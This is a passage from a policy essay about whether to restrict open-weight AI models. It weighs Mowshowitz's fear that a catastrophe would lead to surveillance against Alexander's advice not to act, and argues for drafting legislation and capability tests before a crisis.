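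Mowshowitz doubts that they will. If governments react only after a catastrophe, the models that made it possible will already be on thousands of private computers. He expects that people would then either lose control to AI or keep it by much harsher means. He thinks those means would be at best "some portion of a panopticon", a society in which the authorities can watch everyone, and at worst dictatorship.

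A government in that position would have practical reasons to watch people closely. It could find a dangerous model on a rented server by making cloud companies identify their customers and inspect what those customers run. It would have to search private devices, or have software on them report what they do, to find one on a laptop. As dangerous models became smaller, the government would have to monitor more people.

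Both predictions could be right, depending on when governments become alarmed. If a limited attack alarms them before anyone has published a model capable of mass killing, they can restrict later releases, and the ban Alexander predicts might be enough. If they become alarmed only after such a model is published, a ban on releases is too late, and the surveillance Mowshowitz predicts becomes more likely. The image laws and the slow response to the Hugging Face break-in suggest that limited harm may not alarm governments enough. The response to 9/11, which included a large expansion of government surveillance powers under the PATRIOT Act, suggests that a mass killing would.

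Mowshowitz's objection is a particular problem for Alexander, who values open weights partly for the freedom they give users. Mowshowitz replies that refusing to publish the most dangerous models would have "kept everyone a lot more free" than the controls that would follow a catastrophe. A rule that stops a few developers from publishing some files restricts freedom, but far less than one that lets police inspect everyone's computer.

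He may be too pessimistic about how governments would respond. After the anthrax letters, Congress left laboratories open and regulated access to pathogens. Governments could also respond to a biological attack by screening DNA orders and stockpiling masks, neither of which would require monitoring home computers. They would be more likely to choose those measures if officials had considered them before the attack.

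### Writing the law before the disaster

The best reply to the worry about panicked lawmaking is that people can prepare good laws in advance. Congress had argued for years about the drug law of 1938, its 1962 amendments and the oil-spill law of 1990, but only after a disaster in each case were there enough votes to pass them. According to Mowshowitz, Kasten recommends that everyone working on AI policy write a "February 2020 checklist", a plan for what they will do if a crisis begins as suddenly as the pandemic did.

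Whoever has a proposal ready when lawmakers become willing to act has a large advantage. If criminals used a Chinese open model to shut down American hospitals next month, the obvious proposals in Washington would be a ban on Chinese models and the two bills already before Congress. All three leave large gaps in how they deal with downloaded copies, so none would be a good response to that attack.

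A better draft could require hacking and biology tests for the most capable models before publication, state which results would block a release, and exempt weaker models. The researcher David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants people who dismiss the current incidents to say now what kind of unintended crime by an AI agent would change their minds. Legislators could similarly specify in the draft, while they are calm, what evidence about open models would justify emergency measures. The slow revision of the pathogen rules is also a good reason to include an expiry date or an automatic review.

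Alexander's advice to "take no action" seems to discourage this work, although he doesn't object to otherwise good policies that happen to affect open weights. Drafting a bill, designing a biology test or discussing either with Chinese officials uses up much less political support than campaigning for a ban. An advocate could do all of these and still agree with him that a public campaign should wait. But if advocates leave the work to "the usual government and civil society actors", as he suggests, the proposals will come from people with other aims, such as hurting Chinese competitors.

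Drafting bills in advance has its own problems. Opponents may discover a draft and treat it as a secret plan for a ban. Thresholds also go out of date quickly in AI, so a draft from 2026 might cover the wrong models in 2028. And a prepared bill is not necessarily a good one. With the 1962 amendments, Congress passed a rule designed for one problem because of public anger about another.

Even an excellent draft would save legislators only the time they would spend writing one. Agencies would still have to hire testers, and American diplomats would still have to persuade China to adopt similar rules.
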